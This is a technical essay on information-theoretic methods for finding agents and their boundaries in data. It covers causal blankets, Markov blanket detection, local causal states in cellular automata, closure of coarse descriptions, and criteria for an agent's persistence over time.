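The construction starts with a system already divided into two processes, $X$ and $Y$, which an observer records in discrete time steps. At first we consider only how $X$ affects $Y$. Let $U$ be some summary of $X$'s history. It is sufficient if, once we know $U$ and $Y$'s own history, the rest of $X$'s history makes no difference to the probabilities for $Y$'s next symbol:

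$$P(Y_{t+1} \mid \overleftarrow{x}, \overleftarrow{y}) = P(Y_{t+1} \mid U(\overleftarrow{x}), \overleftarrow{y}).$$

The whole history of $X$ is a sufficient summary of itself, though not a useful one. To find the smallest, Rosas and colleagues group $X$'s histories by what they imply for $Y$:

$$\overleftarrow{x} \sim \overleftarrow{x}' \quad \text{if and only if} \quad P(Y_{t+1} \mid \overleftarrow{x}, \overleftarrow{y}) = P(Y_{t+1} \mid \overleftarrow{x}', \overleftarrow{y}) \ \text{ for every } \overleftarrow{y}.$$

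As with causal states, a summary that merged histories from different groups would predict worse, in this case when combined with at least one history of $Y$. Every sufficient summary therefore determines the group, and the grouping is unique apart from the names of the groups.

The active variable $A$ groups $X$'s histories by what they imply for $Y$'s next symbol, and the sensory variable $S$ groups $Y$'s histories by what they imply for $X$'s next symbol. Together, $A$ and $S$ form the causal blanket, which requires no steady state and exists even if the process is neither stationary nor ergodic.

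If $X$ contains all the cleaner's variables and $Y$ everything else in the flat, $A$ might be little more than the current wheel command. $S$ is a function of the environment's past, so it need not correspond to a sensor. If the bumper counts as part of the cleaner, $S$ would include whether furniture is in the cleaner's way, because that determines whether the bumper is about to fire.

The memory of the sofa no longer causes difficulty. It is not part of $A$ as long as it has no effect on the flat at the next step, and the definition allows it to be correlated with the sofa. A blanket therefore contains much less information than the agent's state. If the cleaner has a timer that will send it home in ten minutes, its causal states as a channel must track the timer, because they predict actions at all future times. The blanket leaves the timer out because it concerns only the next step. For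 the same reason, the blanket need not be unifilar, meaning that the present blanket and the next symbols may not determine the next blanket.

The equivalence relation compares probabilities for every pair of histories, including pairs that may never occur. Rosas and colleagues assume that all these probabilities are well defined, and without that assumption there may be no smallest summary. For example, suppose that at each step $X$ draws one of three cards and $Y$ draws one of the remaining two. One step later, a lamp on $Y$'s side lights if $X$ had card 1 and $Y$ had card 2. A summary that records only whether $X$ had card 1 is sufficient. A summary that records only whether $X$ had card 3 is also sufficient, because the lamp can light only when $Y$ has card 2, and then $X$ must have had either 1 or 3. A smallest summary would have to be computable from either of these summaries alone,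 but only a constant meets that condition, and a constant isn't sufficient because it doesn't predict the lamp.

The blanket must also consist of two separate summaries, one from each side, though the published definition doesn't make this explicit. Suppose each half copies the other's last symbol, with an occasional error. The blanket is then the pair of last symbols, or two bits. A single bit recording whether the two symbols are equal would carry the same influence, because that bit and the history of one half together determine the last symbol of the other. That bit is a smaller summary of the two histories together, but it doesn't split into a sensory and an active part.

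### What the blanket does not carry

Transfer entropy measures the influence that the blanket carries. From $X$ to $Y$ it is

$$TE(X \to Y) = I(\overleftarrow{X}; Y_{t+1} \mid \overleftarrow{Y}),$$

the information that $X$'s past gives about $Y$'s next symbol beyond what $Y$'s own past gives. Because $A$ is sufficient, replacing $X$'s whole history by $A$ leaves this quantity unchanged.

The two halves can still be related in a way that neither transfer entropy measures. To find out how much, Rosas and colleagues turn to integrated information, a measure of how far a system's behaviour departs from that of two separate parts. Several versions exist. In theirs, one finds the model closest to the real process in which each half's next symbol depends only on its own history, then measures the distance from the real process to that model. The distance works out as

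$$\tilde\varphi = H(X_{t+1} \mid \overleftarrow{X}) + H(Y_{t+1} \mid \overleftarrow{Y}) - H(X_{t+1}, Y_{t+1} \mid \overleftarrow{X}, \overleftarrow{Y}),$$

where $H$ is entropy. In words, it is the uncertainty that remains when we predict the halves separately, minus the uncertainty when we predict them together. If we subtract and add back the uncertainty about each half given both histories, the expression separates into three parts:

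$$\tilde\varphi = TE(X \to Y) + TE(Y \to X) + I(X_{t+1}; Y_{t+1} \mid \overleftarrow{X}, \overleftarrow{Y}).$$

The last part, the synergistic term, measures how much information the two next symbols share given the entire past. When it is zero at all times, the two processes are independent given the blanket, which is then a Markov blanket in Pearl's sense. When it is above zero, some of the dependence between the processes does not pass through the blanket.

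The paper gives no numerical example, but a simple one is a fair coin tossed at every step, with both halves copying the result at once. Past tosses don't help predict the next one, so neither half's history influences the other's next symbol. Both transfer entropies are zero and the blanket is trivial, with only one possible value on each side. (Pairs of different histories never occur here, but this doesn't affect the result, since no summary could be smaller than a constant.) Yet the two halves' next symbols are always equal, so each determines the other. The uncertainty is one bit for each half separately and one bit for the pair, which gives $\tilde\varphi = 1 + 1 - 1 = 1$ bit, all of it synergistic.

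| The two halves | Causal blanket | $TE(X \to Y)$ (bits) | $TE(Y \to X)$ (bits) | Synergistic term (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two unrelated coins | trivial | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Both copy the same coin at once | trivial | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| $Y$ tosses a coin, $X$ copies it one step later | $Y$'s last symbol | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Each copies the other's last symbol, with one error in ten | both last symbols | 0.211 | 0.211 | 0 |
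| Each copies the other's last symbol, without errors | trivial | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The cases with a single coin differ only in timing. If an observer timestamps $X$'s symbols one step early, the delayed copy becomes the simultaneous one, and the bit no longer passes through the blanket. The choice of variables has a similar effect. If the coin is a variable on $Y$'s side and both halves copy it a step later, $Y$'s past predicts $X$'s next symbol, so the bit counts as transfer entropy again. The value of the synergistic term doesn't by itself identify its source. Rosas and colleagues acknowledge that the term can come from spurious correlations, for example when the observer samples too rarely, but add that it can also reflect emergent behaviour, in which the whole follows rules that its parts don't follow separately.

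In the error-free exchange, the blanket misses a real influence. Each half's symbol always equals its own symbol from two steps earlier, which went across and came back. Its own past therefore predicts it perfectly, and the other half's past adds nothing to the prediction. Every quantity in the table is zero, even though each half completely controls the other. Errors break the repetition, so only the noisy version has a blanket.

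### From a boundary to an agent

Rosas and colleagues describe their framework as a way to identify perception-action loops directly from data. In such a loop, an agent senses its environment and acts on it. But their theorem guarantees a causal blanket for every split, so finding one is not evidence of a loop. If we put the left wheel and the sofa on one side and the rest of the flat on the other, we still get a sensory variable and an active variable. Markov blankets have a related problem. *Understanding agency through Markov blankets* points out that a rock also has reasonably clear boundaries, but few people would call it an agent.

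The causal blanket improves on the Markov blanket in one respect, because it separates the influence of $X$ on $Y$ from the influence of $Y$ on $X$. But it doesn't establish which of the two is the agent. If we swap $X$ and $Y$, the sensory and active variables swap names and nothing else changes. The flat could then be labelled the agent, with the wheel commands as its sensory input and its obstruction of the cleaner as its action.

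There is also the matter of finding the right split. Each of $n$ variables can go on either side, which makes $2^n$ arrangements. Two of these leave one side empty, and the others come in mirror-image pairs, since the order of the sides makes no difference. That leaves

$$\frac{2^n - 2}{2} = 2^{n-1} - 1$$

splits, or 524,287 for 20 variables. At one second per split, checking them all would take about six days. For 40 variables it would take more than 17,000 years. One second is also optimistic, because each check requires the probabilities of the next symbols given the histories of both halves, and 20 two-valued variables already have over a million joint settings at a single step.

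Rosas and colleagues answer the objection that every split has a blanket by arguing that some splits fit the description of a perception-action loop better than others. If the synergistic term is large, much of the dependence between the halves bypasses the blanket, and the fit is poor. The term could therefore rank candidate splits, with lower values better. Rosas and colleagues report no numerical test of this ranking, and no one appears to have published one since.

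The ranking has a serious weakness even in theory. Suppose the variables' next values are independent of one another given the past of all the variables, as in many simulations. If we record every variable, the synergistic term is zero for all $2^{n-1} - 1$ splits, so the split between the cleaner and the flat ties with the one that puts the sofa and the left wheel together. A low value also doesn't require any interaction, as the two unrelated coins show. To single out an agent, the ranking would need another criterion, perhaps a minimum transfer entropy in each direction, but a dishwasher with a thermostat would pass that test.

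The nearest thing to a test uses a different measure. In *Agency and Integrated Information in a Minimal Sensorimotor Model* (2018), Aguilera, Alquézar and Bedia tried to locate an agent in a system of three two-valued units: a sensor, a motor and an environment. The environment affects the sensor, which affects the motor, which affects the environment. The motor also affects the sensor directly, and the researchers varied the strength of this connection. They calculated $\Phi$ for different groups of units. This measure comes from integrated information theory, a theory developed to explain consciousness. $\Phi$ is large when the units' effects on one another can't be reduced to those of separate parts, and the theory puts a boundary around the group with the highest value.

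When the connection back to the sensor was strong, the sensor and motor together had the highest value, as one would hope. When it was weak, all three units together had the highest value. At an intermediate strength of about 1.1, the group with the highest value depended on the units' state, so the boundary moved back and forth. Aguilera and colleagues take such switching as a possible mark of agency. They also evolved small agents to stay in whichever of two squares was lit, and found that when the task was not trivial, the successful agents were close to a similar transition.

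This is encouraging for the general idea of using integration to locate a boundary, but not for the synergistic term. Each of the three units draws its next value independently given the previous state, so the term is zero for all three ways of dividing them, at every connection strength. $\Phi$ distinguishes the three divisions because it is calculated from what the units do under every possible perturbation. That calculation requires the full causal model of the system, which someone with only a recording doesn't have.

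### Searching raw data for boundaries

Checking every split is unnecessary if there is a good way to propose a few. Beck and Ramstead, in *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery* (2025), note that the number of possible blankets grows combinatorially with the number of components. They avoid the search by fitting a model that labels each observed component as one of three types: external, blanket or internal. External and internal variables cannot directly influence each other in the model, and the fitting procedure looks for the labels that best explain the data. As *Design, Cups, and Blankets* (2026) observes, the method finds whichever blanket the data support most strongly, with no guidance about what that blanket should mean. The labels can change over time, so the method can follow a moving boundary.

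Gunnar Zarncke, who runs the German AI-alignment nonprofit aintelope, has a project called Unsupervised Agent Discovery. According to Foresight Institute's *Gunnar Zarncke*, which lists it as a 2026 project, the goal is to find agents inside complex systems without assuming them in advance, partly so that regulators can detect agents regardless of what their designers say about them.

Zarncke's program starts with a table of unlabelled numbers over time. It discards variables that hardly change, then sorts the others into a chosen number of clusters, so that variables with high mutual information end up together. Each cluster is a candidate agent. The program divides the variables into those inside the candidate and those outside, and tests whether

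$$I(M_{t+1}; E_{t+1} \mid M_t, S_t, A_t) \le \varepsilon,$$

where $\varepsilon$ is a small amount of leakage that the user tolerates. An exact zero would be too strict, because real boundaries leak, and an agent with a perfectly tight one could not learn anything. If the clusters fail, the program tries again with a smaller number of them. Once they pass, it classifies the variables of each cluster as sensory, active or internal.

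The condition concerns values one step ahead, so it differs from the single-moment condition that Rosas and colleagues criticise. It resembles their synergistic term but conditions only on the candidate's present state, not on the histories of both sides. As a result, it can miss a direct influence. Suppose $Y$ is a fresh coin toss at each step, $X$ copies it one step later, and we treat $X$ as an internal variable with no sensory variable. The next value of $X$ is $Y$'s present toss, and the next value of $Y$ is a new toss. These are independent, so the candidate satisfies the condition, although the environment controls it completely.

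Zarncke tested the program on simulated data from several simple finite-state controllers in a shared environment. When the agents used the same resources or otherwise interacted, the program quickly merged them into one. This is a serious failure, because agents are worth finding mainly for their interactions with others. The program also needed a lot of data and tended to misclassify variables that rarely changed. Zarncke redesigned the controllers to avoid rare changes, which made the classification more useful. As a result, though, the tests don't show how the program would handle an agent with a rarely used emergency mode.

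In another result, a version of the shared coin, the program treats several solar panels in different places as a single agent if they respond to sunlight in exactly the same way. Zarncke found this counterintuitive at first but came to think it made sense. It does make sense if the recording is the only evidence, because the panels' values are always equal and nothing in the data separates them. But someone who wanted to count the panels would get the wrong number.

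The program uses Markov blankets rather than causal states. It measures dependence between variables at particular times and does not group histories by the futures they predict. Zarncke has proposed looking for memory by checking whether an internal variable's past helps to predict the agent's next internal state, but the program does not include this test yet. The test would be a step towards computational mechanics, though a variable that merely changes slowly can also pass it. Zarncke does not claim that the method can find agents in real-world data yet. An unrecorded common cause, or an agent that changed during the recording, could lead the program to put the boundary in the wrong place.

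Causal blankets might have kept the interacting controllers apart, because influence that takes a time step to arrive counts as transfer entropy and doesn't raise the synergistic term. But if the simulation updates its variables independently given the past, the term doesn't distinguish the correct boundaries from any others.

Another approach is to interfere with the system rather than only record it. In *Discovering agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) present what they describe as the first causal discovery algorithm for finding agents from empirical data. Zarncke considers such interventions promising but outside the scope of his own work. Interventions would help with the two halves that copy each other without errors. No recording of that system, however long, shows any sign of influence in either direction, but if we flip one symbol in $X$, the next symbol in $Y$ changes too.

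## Finding an agent when its variables are not given

The methods for drawing a boundary start from a list of variables, each of which belongs either to the agent or to its environment. For some things there is no such list. If we film the vacuum cleaner from the ceiling and treat each pixel's brightness as a variable, a pixel that shows the cleaner now will show bare carpet a minute later, so no fixed set of pixels corresponds to the cleaner. Listing atoms instead could work for the cleaner, which keeps nearly all of its atoms as it moves, but not for a candle flame, which burns new gas at every moment, or a living cell, which replaces its molecules as it feeds.

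Two constructions from computational mechanics avoid this problem. Local causal states label every point of a field, such as the film, by the predictions its immediate past supports. A moving thing then shows up as a disturbance in the pattern of labels, wherever it is. The second construction, closure, is a property of coarse descriptions, such as the number of molecules in a room, which stays well defined while individual molecules come and go. This number is closed if its own history predicts its future as well as a full account of the molecules would.

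### Light cones and local causal states

Researchers usually demonstrate local causal states on cellular automata. The simplest kind is a row of cells, each holding 0 or 1. All the cells update at once, and each cell's new value depends only on its own value and those of its two neighbours. Three cells can hold eight combinations of values, and a rule assigns a new value to each combination, so there are $2^8 = 256$ rules, numbered from 0 to 255. Stacking the rows in order of time gives a spacetime field, which corresponds to the film.

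We could treat each whole row as a single symbol and build an ordinary epsilon-machine. But a row of 100 cells has $2^{100}$ possible values, and the causal states would describe the whole row rather than anything inside it. Rupe and Crutchfield (2018), in *Local Causal States and Discrete Coherent Structures*, use a local version instead. It relies on the fact that influence spreads at a limited speed $c$, which here is one cell per step. The past light cone of the cell at position $r$ and time $t$ contains the cell itself and every earlier cell that could have affected it:

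$$L^-(r,t) = \{(r',t') : t' \le t,\ |r'-r| \le c(t-t')\}.$$

The future light cone contains every later cell that it could affect:

$$L^+(r,t) = \{(r',t') : t' > t,\ |r'-r| \le c(t'-t)\}.$$

(The published definitions have both time differences the wrong way round.) These cones take the place of the history and the future. Two past cones with contents $\ell$ and $\ell'$ are equivalent if they give the same probabilities for the contents of the future cone:

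$$\ell \sim \ell' \quad \text{if and only if} \quad P(L^+ \mid \ell) = P(L^+ \mid \ell').$$

A local causal state is a set of equivalent past cones. The definition has to use probabilities even though the rule is deterministic, because the future cone also depends on cells outside the past cone. For instance, the right-hand neighbour's next value depends partly on the cell two places to the right, which is not in the past cone.

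A past cone that reaches three steps back contains $1+3+5+7 = 16$ cells. The seven oldest cells determine the other nine through the rule, so at most 128 past cones can occur, however long the row is. This makes the local states far easier to estimate than those of the whole row. The estimate pools cones from across the field, which assumes that a given past cone leads to the same probabilities wherever and whenever it occurs.

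The proofs that causal states are sufficient, minimal and unique carry over to the local version. *Automatic Filters for the Detection of Coherent Structure in Spatiotemporal Systems* (Shalizi, Haslinger and colleagues, 2005) also points out that the local states at all points of a region together predict the region's future as well as its whole past does, even if the region is the entire row.

### Structures as breaks in a pattern

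Rupe and Crutchfield begin with the background. They call a region a domain if its local causal states repeat at regular intervals in both space and time, even if its raw values do not. Under rule 18, for example, a cell becomes 1 only if it is 0 and exactly one of its neighbours is 1. The typical background looks random, but in every row, alternate cells are always 0, while the cells in between can be 0 or 1. The two local causal states, "always 0" and "either", form a checkerboard in space and time.

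A coherent structure is a connected region outside the domain that has domain states on both sides at each time, so it is localised. It must also persist, meaning that the region it occupies at the next step is within reach of the region it occupies now. (Read literally, the published formula requires every cell of the new region to be within reach of every cell of the old one. A stationary structure three cells wide would not satisfy this, so the condition presumably means that each new cell is within reach of some old one.) The structure can move and change shape, and its cells can differ from one step to the next.

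Rule 54 gives an example that can be followed by hand. A cell changes its value if at least one of its neighbours is 1, and otherwise keeps it. In the background, the pattern 0001 repeats along the row. One step later, the row consists of repeats of 1110, and then 0001 returns, two cells along from where it was. After four steps the row is back where it started. Now suppose that the left half of the row is in the 0001 phase while the right half is in the 1110 phase. The next four steps are:

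```
time 0   0 0 0 1 0 0|0 1 0 1|1 1 0 1 1 1 0 1 1 1
time 1   1 0 1 1 1 0 1|1 1 0 0|0 1 0 0 0 1 0 0 0
time 2   0 1 0 0 0 1 0 0|0 1 0 1|1 1 0 1 1 1 0 1
time 3   1 1 1 0 1 1 1 0 1|1 1 0 0|0 1 0 0 0 1 0
time 4   0 0 0 1 0 0 0 1 0 0|0 1 0 1|1 1 0 1 1 1
```

The movement here would be hard to see without the vertical bars. In an undisturbed background, any four neighbouring cells contain either one 1 or three, but the four cells between the bars contain two. This group moves one cell to the right at every step, alternating between 0101 and 1100, and by time 4 it has none of its original cells. Rupe and Crutchfield call this particle $\gamma^+$. Its mirror image, $\gamma^-$, moves left.

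Counting 1s works for this background, but Rupe and Crutchfield's procedure requires neither that count nor knowledge of the rule. They started rule 54 from a random row, recorded the field and estimated the local causal states from light cones three steps deep. The background had eight states, one for each position in 0001 and one for each position in 1110. They then coloured points in these states white and all other points black, and the $\gamma$ particles appeared as black diagonal tracks. Each particle consists of eight further states, which recur every two steps.

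Rupe and Crutchfield compared the result with an older method's, which uses the rule itself to work out what the background can be. The two methods gave exactly the same background for rule 54. They gave different results for individual cells at the edges of particles but found the same four types of particle.

The procedure is less automatic when the background is random. Under rule 18, the particles are places where the checkerboard shifts by one cell. The number of 0s between one 1 and the next in a row is odd in the background and even at a particle. The particles move at random, and when two meet, their shifts cancel and both disappear. Rupe and Crutchfield found that removing the two background states left other states besides those of the particles. They had to check the remaining states against the definition of a coherent structure to identify the particles, and they left the reason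 for the extra states to future work.

### Structure and influence

Shalizi and colleagues had already used local causal states to find particles, without a formal definition of a background. They gave each point a number, $-\log_2 P(s)$, where $P(s)$ is the overall probability of its local causal state $s$. Rarer states get higher numbers. In an undisturbed rule 54 field, all eight states are equally common, so each gets 3 bits. A state that occurs at one point in a thousand gets about 10 bits.

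On a map of these numbers, the particles of rule 54 stood out, including the phase shifts that are hard to see in the raw field. The same procedure worked without adjustment on rule 110, whose background and particles are entirely different. But the map shows only how rare each state is. Rupe and Crutchfield point out that it can't distinguish one type of structure from another, though the state labels can.

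Shalizi and colleagues also tried a measure that is closer to what most people would want from an agent. They changed a small patch of cells, ran the automaton forward and counted how many cells ended up different. If the change had large effects, they classed the patch as part of an autonomous object, one that drives what happens around it. If the surroundings soon undid the change, they classed the patch as a dependent part.

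A structure can score high on one measure and low on the other. Under rule 146, the field divides into domains separated by wandering walls. The walls have rare states, so they score high on the first measure. But changing a wall has little effect, because the disorder on either side determines where it goes. The same happens in a two-dimensional automaton whose four colours form a cycle, where a cell takes the next colour if at least two of its neighbours have it. Rotating spirals form and compete for space. The boundaries between spirals have the highest complexity, but changing them has the smallest effects. Changing the core of a spiral has the largest.

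A region can be clearly structured and still have little influence on anything. A recording is enough to measure how rare the region's states are, but measuring its influence requires repeatedly interfering with the system, which is often impossible outside a simulation.

### What the local construction can pick out

The method's main achievement for identifying agents is that it finds the particle's location without a template of $\gamma^+$ or a list of the cells that belong to it. It also works when the particle's material is completely replaced, because it follows a pattern of states from one set of cells to the next.

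The definition includes many things that are not agents. Rupe and Crutchfield's examples from nature are hurricanes and Jupiter's Great Red Spot. A vortex constantly takes in new air or water but keeps its shape, as an organism does, and it would qualify as readily as a bacterium swimming in a uniform liquid. The spiral cores are not agents either, because although they drive their surroundings, they are only rotating patterns of colour.

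The background also has to be regular. In the ceiling film, a plain carpet might be regular enough for the cleaner to stand out, but the sofa would stand out too. If the cleaner pushed up against the sofa, the two would form one connected region and count as one structure. A crowded room or a forest may have no repeating pattern for anything to break.

Collisions cause a different difficulty. When $\gamma^+$ meets $\gamma^-$ under rule 54, they produce a third particle, $\beta$, which repeats every four steps. Rupe and Crutchfield describe $\beta$ as a bound state of the two because it contains some of their local causal states and a trace of the background that lay between them. We could say that both particles survive inside $\beta$, that one absorbed the other, or that both ended and a new one began. The definition of a coherent structure links a region to the one it grew out of, but $\beta$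 grew out of two. We can therefore use the definition to detect a structure after the collision, but not to determine which of the earlier particles it is.

### Three kinds of closure

Particles under rule 54 behave deterministically, so anyone who knew their types and positions could predict their collisions without following individual cells. *Software in the natural world* (Rosas, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) studies when such a higher-level description is possible in general. It compares these descriptions to software, where the result of adding two numbers depends on the numbers but not on what each electron in the computer is doing.

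Let $X$ be a process that describes a system in full detail, and let $Z$ be a coarse-graining of $X$, which merges detailed states into fewer, larger ones. Usually $Z_t = f(X_t)$, so the present detailed state determines the coarse one. Rosas and colleagues define three ways in which $Z$ can be self-contained.

Informational closure means that the detailed history adds nothing to predictions of $Z$ beyond what $Z$'s own history provides:

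$$I(\overleftarrow{X}; \overrightarrow{Z} \mid \overleftarrow{Z}) = 0.$$

Causal closure compares two sets of states. One is the ordinary set of causal states of $Z$, which groups histories of $Z$ by the futures of $Z$ that they predict. The other groups histories of $X$, again by the futures of $Z$ that they predict:

$$\overleftarrow{x} \sim \overleftarrow{x}' \quad \text{if and only if} \quad P(\overrightarrow{Z} \mid \overleftarrow{x}) = P(\overrightarrow{Z} \mid \overleftarrow{x}').$$

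Rosas and colleagues call the machine with these states the upsilon-machine. It includes every detail that affects the future of $Z$, even those that may not be visible in $Z$. $Z$ is causally closed if the two sets of states match one to one. As with causal states in general, calling this "causal" justifies claims about interventions only if $X$ leaves nothing out.

Computational closure means that the causal states of $Z$ are a function of the causal states of $X$. We can then get the epsilon-machine of $Z$ by merging states in the epsilon-machine of $X$, instead of building a new one from the coarse data.

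Informational and causal closure are equivalent. If $Z$ is informationally closed, its causal states predict its future as well as the full detailed history does. The upsilon-machine's states are the smallest summary that does this, so $Z$'s causal states determine them, which makes them a function of $Z$'s history. $Z$'s causal states are the smallest summary of that history that predicts equally well, so the upsilon-machine's states also determine $Z$'s causal states, and the two sets of states match one to one. Conversely, if the states match, they predict equally well, so causal closure implies informational closure.

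Causal closure implies computational closure if $Z_t$ depends only on the present detailed state. The probability of any future of $Z$ is then the sum of the probabilities of the detailed futures that produce it. Histories in the same causal state of $X$ give the same probabilities for all detailed futures, so they also share a state of the upsilon-machine. If $Z$ is causally closed, the upsilon-machine's states are the causal states of $Z$.

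Computational closure does not imply informational or causal closure. In an example that Rosas and colleagues adapt from earlier work, a device in effect tosses a coin one step ahead, stores the result and then displays it. The display is a series of fair coin tosses, which has one causal state. Merging all the device's states gives this single state, so the display is computationally closed. But anyone who can see the stored result knows the next symbol for certain, which is one bit more than the display's history provides. The display is therefore not informationally or causally closed.

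The condition that $Z_t$ depends only on the present is also necessary, although the example that Rosas and colleagues give for this fails. Their coarse description shows the detailed process one step late, so the detailed history already contains the description's next symbol, and the description is not closed unless the process is perfectly predictable. An example that works takes $X$ to be a series of fair coin tosses and $Z$ to be a record of the last two tosses. The history of $Z$ contains every past toss, so $Z$ is informationally closed. $Z$ has two causal states, since the latest toss will appear again in the next record, but $X$ has only one, so the causal states of $Z$ can't be a function of those of $X$.

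### A gas in two chambers

Rosas and colleagues apply these definitions to the Ehrenfest model, a standard model of diffusion. A gas of $n$ molecules occupies two connected chambers. At each step we pick one molecule at random and, with probability $q$, move it to the other chamber. The detailed description $X$ records which chamber each molecule is in, and the coarse description $Z$ is the number of molecules in the left chamber.

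When $z$ molecules are on the left, the chance of picking one of them is $z/n$. So $Z$ falls by one with probability $qz/n$, rises by one with probability $q(n-z)/n$, and otherwise stays the same. These probabilities depend only on $z$, so knowing which molecules are on the left would not improve the forecast of $Z$. $Z$ is therefore informationally closed, and so also causally and computationally closed.

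With four molecules and $q = 1/2$, the detailed description has 16 equally likely causal states and a statistical complexity of 4 bits. The count of molecules on the left has five causal states and a complexity of about 2.03 bits. If three molecules are on the left, the count falls with probability 3/8, rises with probability 1/8 and stays the same with probability 1/2, whichever three they are.

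An even coarser description may not be closed. Suppose we record only whether the left chamber holds more molecules than the right. When it does, it holds three or four. With three, the chance of losing its majority at the next step is 3/8, but with four it is zero, because only one molecule can move at a time. The detailed state therefore improves the forecast, so this description is not closed.

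This description has only two values, yet its epsilon-machine is larger than that of the full gas. When the left chamber gains the majority, it always holds exactly three molecules. The longer it keeps the majority, the more likely it is to have gained a fourth, so the chance of losing the majority at the next step falls from 0.375 to 0.300, then to about 0.268, approaching 0.25 without reaching it. Each length of time the chamber has held the majority gives a different forecast, so there are infinitely many causal states, which could not be produced by merging the original 16 states.

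| Coarse description | Informationally and causally closed | Computationally closed |
|---|---|---|
| Number of molecules on the left | yes | yes |
| Whether the left chamber holds more | no | no |
| Display of a coin tossed one step ahead | no | yes |
| Last two tosses of a coin | yes | no |

When the detailed process depends only on its present state, one can find some closed descriptions by sorting the detailed states into groups and checking whether all the states in a group have the same total probability of moving into each group. If they do, the description that records only the group is closed. Mathematicians call such a process lumpable and have algorithms for finding suitable groups. Rosas and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, one can search for closed descriptions of other processes by applying these algorithms to the causal states. They also note that most ways of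 merging states fail the test, so exact closure is unusual.

### Many closed levels

Closure is common in the gas. The position of a single molecule is closed, because the molecule changes chambers with probability $q/n$ whatever the others do. For any group of $m$ molecules, the number $k$ on the left is also closed, because it falls with probability $qk/n$ and rises with probability $q(m-k)/n$. A gas of four molecules has 15 such groups, counting single molecules and all four together, so these counts alone give 15 closed descriptions.

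Many of the closed levels overlap without either containing the other, such as the count for molecules 1 and 2 and the count for molecules 2 and 3. In other systems the closed levels are nested. Rosas and colleagues describe a walker that moves at random around a network of five tightly connected communities, two of 10 nodes and three of 20. Links within a community all have the same strength, as do the weaker links between communities. The walker's exact position is one of 80 nodes. Its community forms a closed description, and so does the size of that community, which is either 10 or 20 nodes.

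Some closed descriptions are trivial. A constant is always closed, since there is nothing to predict, and so is pure noise. In the gas with $q = 1/2$, the count switches between odd and even with probability 1/2 at every step, so its parity is a series of fair coin tosses that no detail of the gas would help to predict. Rosas and colleagues handle these cases by comparing epsilon-machines instead of descriptions. Constants and noise both have a single causal state, so they count as the same trivial level, and exact copies of a process count only once. This shortens the list, but the 15 counts in the gas all remain because none is a relabelling of another.

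Shalizi and Moore offer a way to choose among levels, though the choice depends on the observer. They start from whatever the observer can measure and wants to predict. If the present measurements don't predict their own future as well as possible, the observer adds distinctions until they do. In the four-molecule gas, an observer who cares about which chamber is fuller would first have to distinguish three molecules on the left from four, then two from fewer than two, and finally one from none, which gives the full count. The observer never needs to know which molecules are where. But an observer interested only in molecule 1 can stop at once, since its position is already closed.

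Shalizi and Moore defend this dependence on the observer on the grounds that physicists successfully describe the same fluid by its overall temperature and pressure, by local densities, or by the distribution of its molecules' positions and speeds. A theory that allowed only one correct level would have to reject two of these descriptions. But this dependence also means that closure gives an observer trying to identify an agent a set of candidate descriptions, which the observer has to narrow down according to their interests.

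Some of these candidates do look like the states of an agent. Rosas and colleagues examine the Hopfield network, a simple model of memory in which a network of on-off neurons settles into one of several stored patterns. The similarities between the present activity and each pattern determine the probabilities of the network's next state, so they form a closed description. For a network with a thousand neurons and five patterns, five numbers would be enough to follow recall. These numbers describe the network's state well, once we have decided to study the network.

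Other closed quantities never change. Under rule 150, a cell becomes 1 if an odd number of cells among itself and its two neighbours are 1, and 0 otherwise. If we join the ends of the row, each old cell contributes to exactly three new ones, so whether the row contains an odd or even number of 1s stays the same. This quantity is closed and, from a random start, carries one bit of information about the initial row forever, but no one would take it for an agent.

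A more serious problem is that agents that respond to their surroundings usually fail the test. Let $X$ describe the whole flat and let $Z$ describe only the vacuum cleaner, including its sensors and memory. If the cleaner is about to run into a chair that it has not yet detected, we can predict the bump from $X$ but not from the cleaner's own history, so $Z$ is not closed. A cleaner that ignored its sensors and ran its motors on a fixed timetable would do better, since we could predict all its motor commands from the timetable. We could restore closure by including the furniture in $Z$, but $Z$ would then be a coarse description of the cleaner and the flat together, with no boundary between them. We could also take the cleaner's observations as given, as the epsilon-transducer does, but then someone has to decide which variables are observations.

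## Whether it is still the same agent later

An epsilon-machine doesn't determine whether the vacuum cleaner is still the same agent after the manufacturer replaces its software overnight and the owner replaces its battery, brushes and wheels over the next few years. The machine describes a process as a whole, and its states are kinds of situation that can recur. When the golden mean process is in state A at step 5 and again at step 9, the same predictions hold at both steps. If at step 7 someone swapped the device that produces the symbols for another in the same state, every probability would stay the same, and so would the epsilon-machine.

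The theory has no criterion of persistence, but we can try three:

1. Same machine: an agent persists as long as one machine describes its behaviour throughout.
2. Unbroken path: it persists as long as each of its states leads to the next by a transition that the machine allows.
3. Information passed on: it persists as long as each of its states carries a lot of information about the next.

The same-machine and path criteria are reconstructions from the theory's definitions. The information criterion comes from Krakauer, Bertschinger and colleagues (2020), in *The information theory of individuality*. If nearly as much information as possible passes from one moment to the next, they count that as evidence for an individual.

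### A learner that never returns to a state

These criteria can disagree even about a very simple learner. At each step it outputs a 0 or a 1 and then observes a 0 or a 1. After $h$ ones in $n$ observations, it outputs 1 with probability

$$\frac{h+1}{n+2}.$$

It therefore starts at 1/2 and moves towards the frequency of 1s that it has observed.

As a channel, this learner has a separate causal state for each pair $(h,n)$. Two pairs may give the same probability now, but they will differ after one more observation. For example, $(0,0)$ and $(1,2)$ both give 1/2, but after another 1 they give 2/3 and 3/5. In general, if the present probability is $r$, observing a 1 raises it to

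$$r + \frac{1-r}{n+3}.$$

Since $r$ is always less than 1, pairs with the same $r$ but different $n$ give different results.

The learner's states never recur, because $n$ goes up by one at every step. *What Is a Pattern in Statistical Mechanics?* (2026) distinguishes recurrent causal states, to which a machine returns repeatedly, from transient ones, which it leaves for good. Transient states usually represent synchronisation with the recurrent ones. The learner has only transient states, so it never finishes synchronising. As with the latching agent, we have to watch it from the start.

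The learner's rule never changes, so one infinite machine always describes it, and it remains the same agent by the same-machine criterion. But a researcher who fits machines to short records of its outputs would probably disagree. Suppose 300 of the first 1,000 observations are 1s, and 6,300 of the next 9,000. The learner outputs 1 with probability 0.30 after the first 1,000 observations and 0.66 after all 10,000. Over any 20 steps near either point, this probability changes by less than 0.02. A short record from each point would therefore look like tosses of a different coin, each with a one-state machine, and the researcher might conclude that one agent had replaced another.

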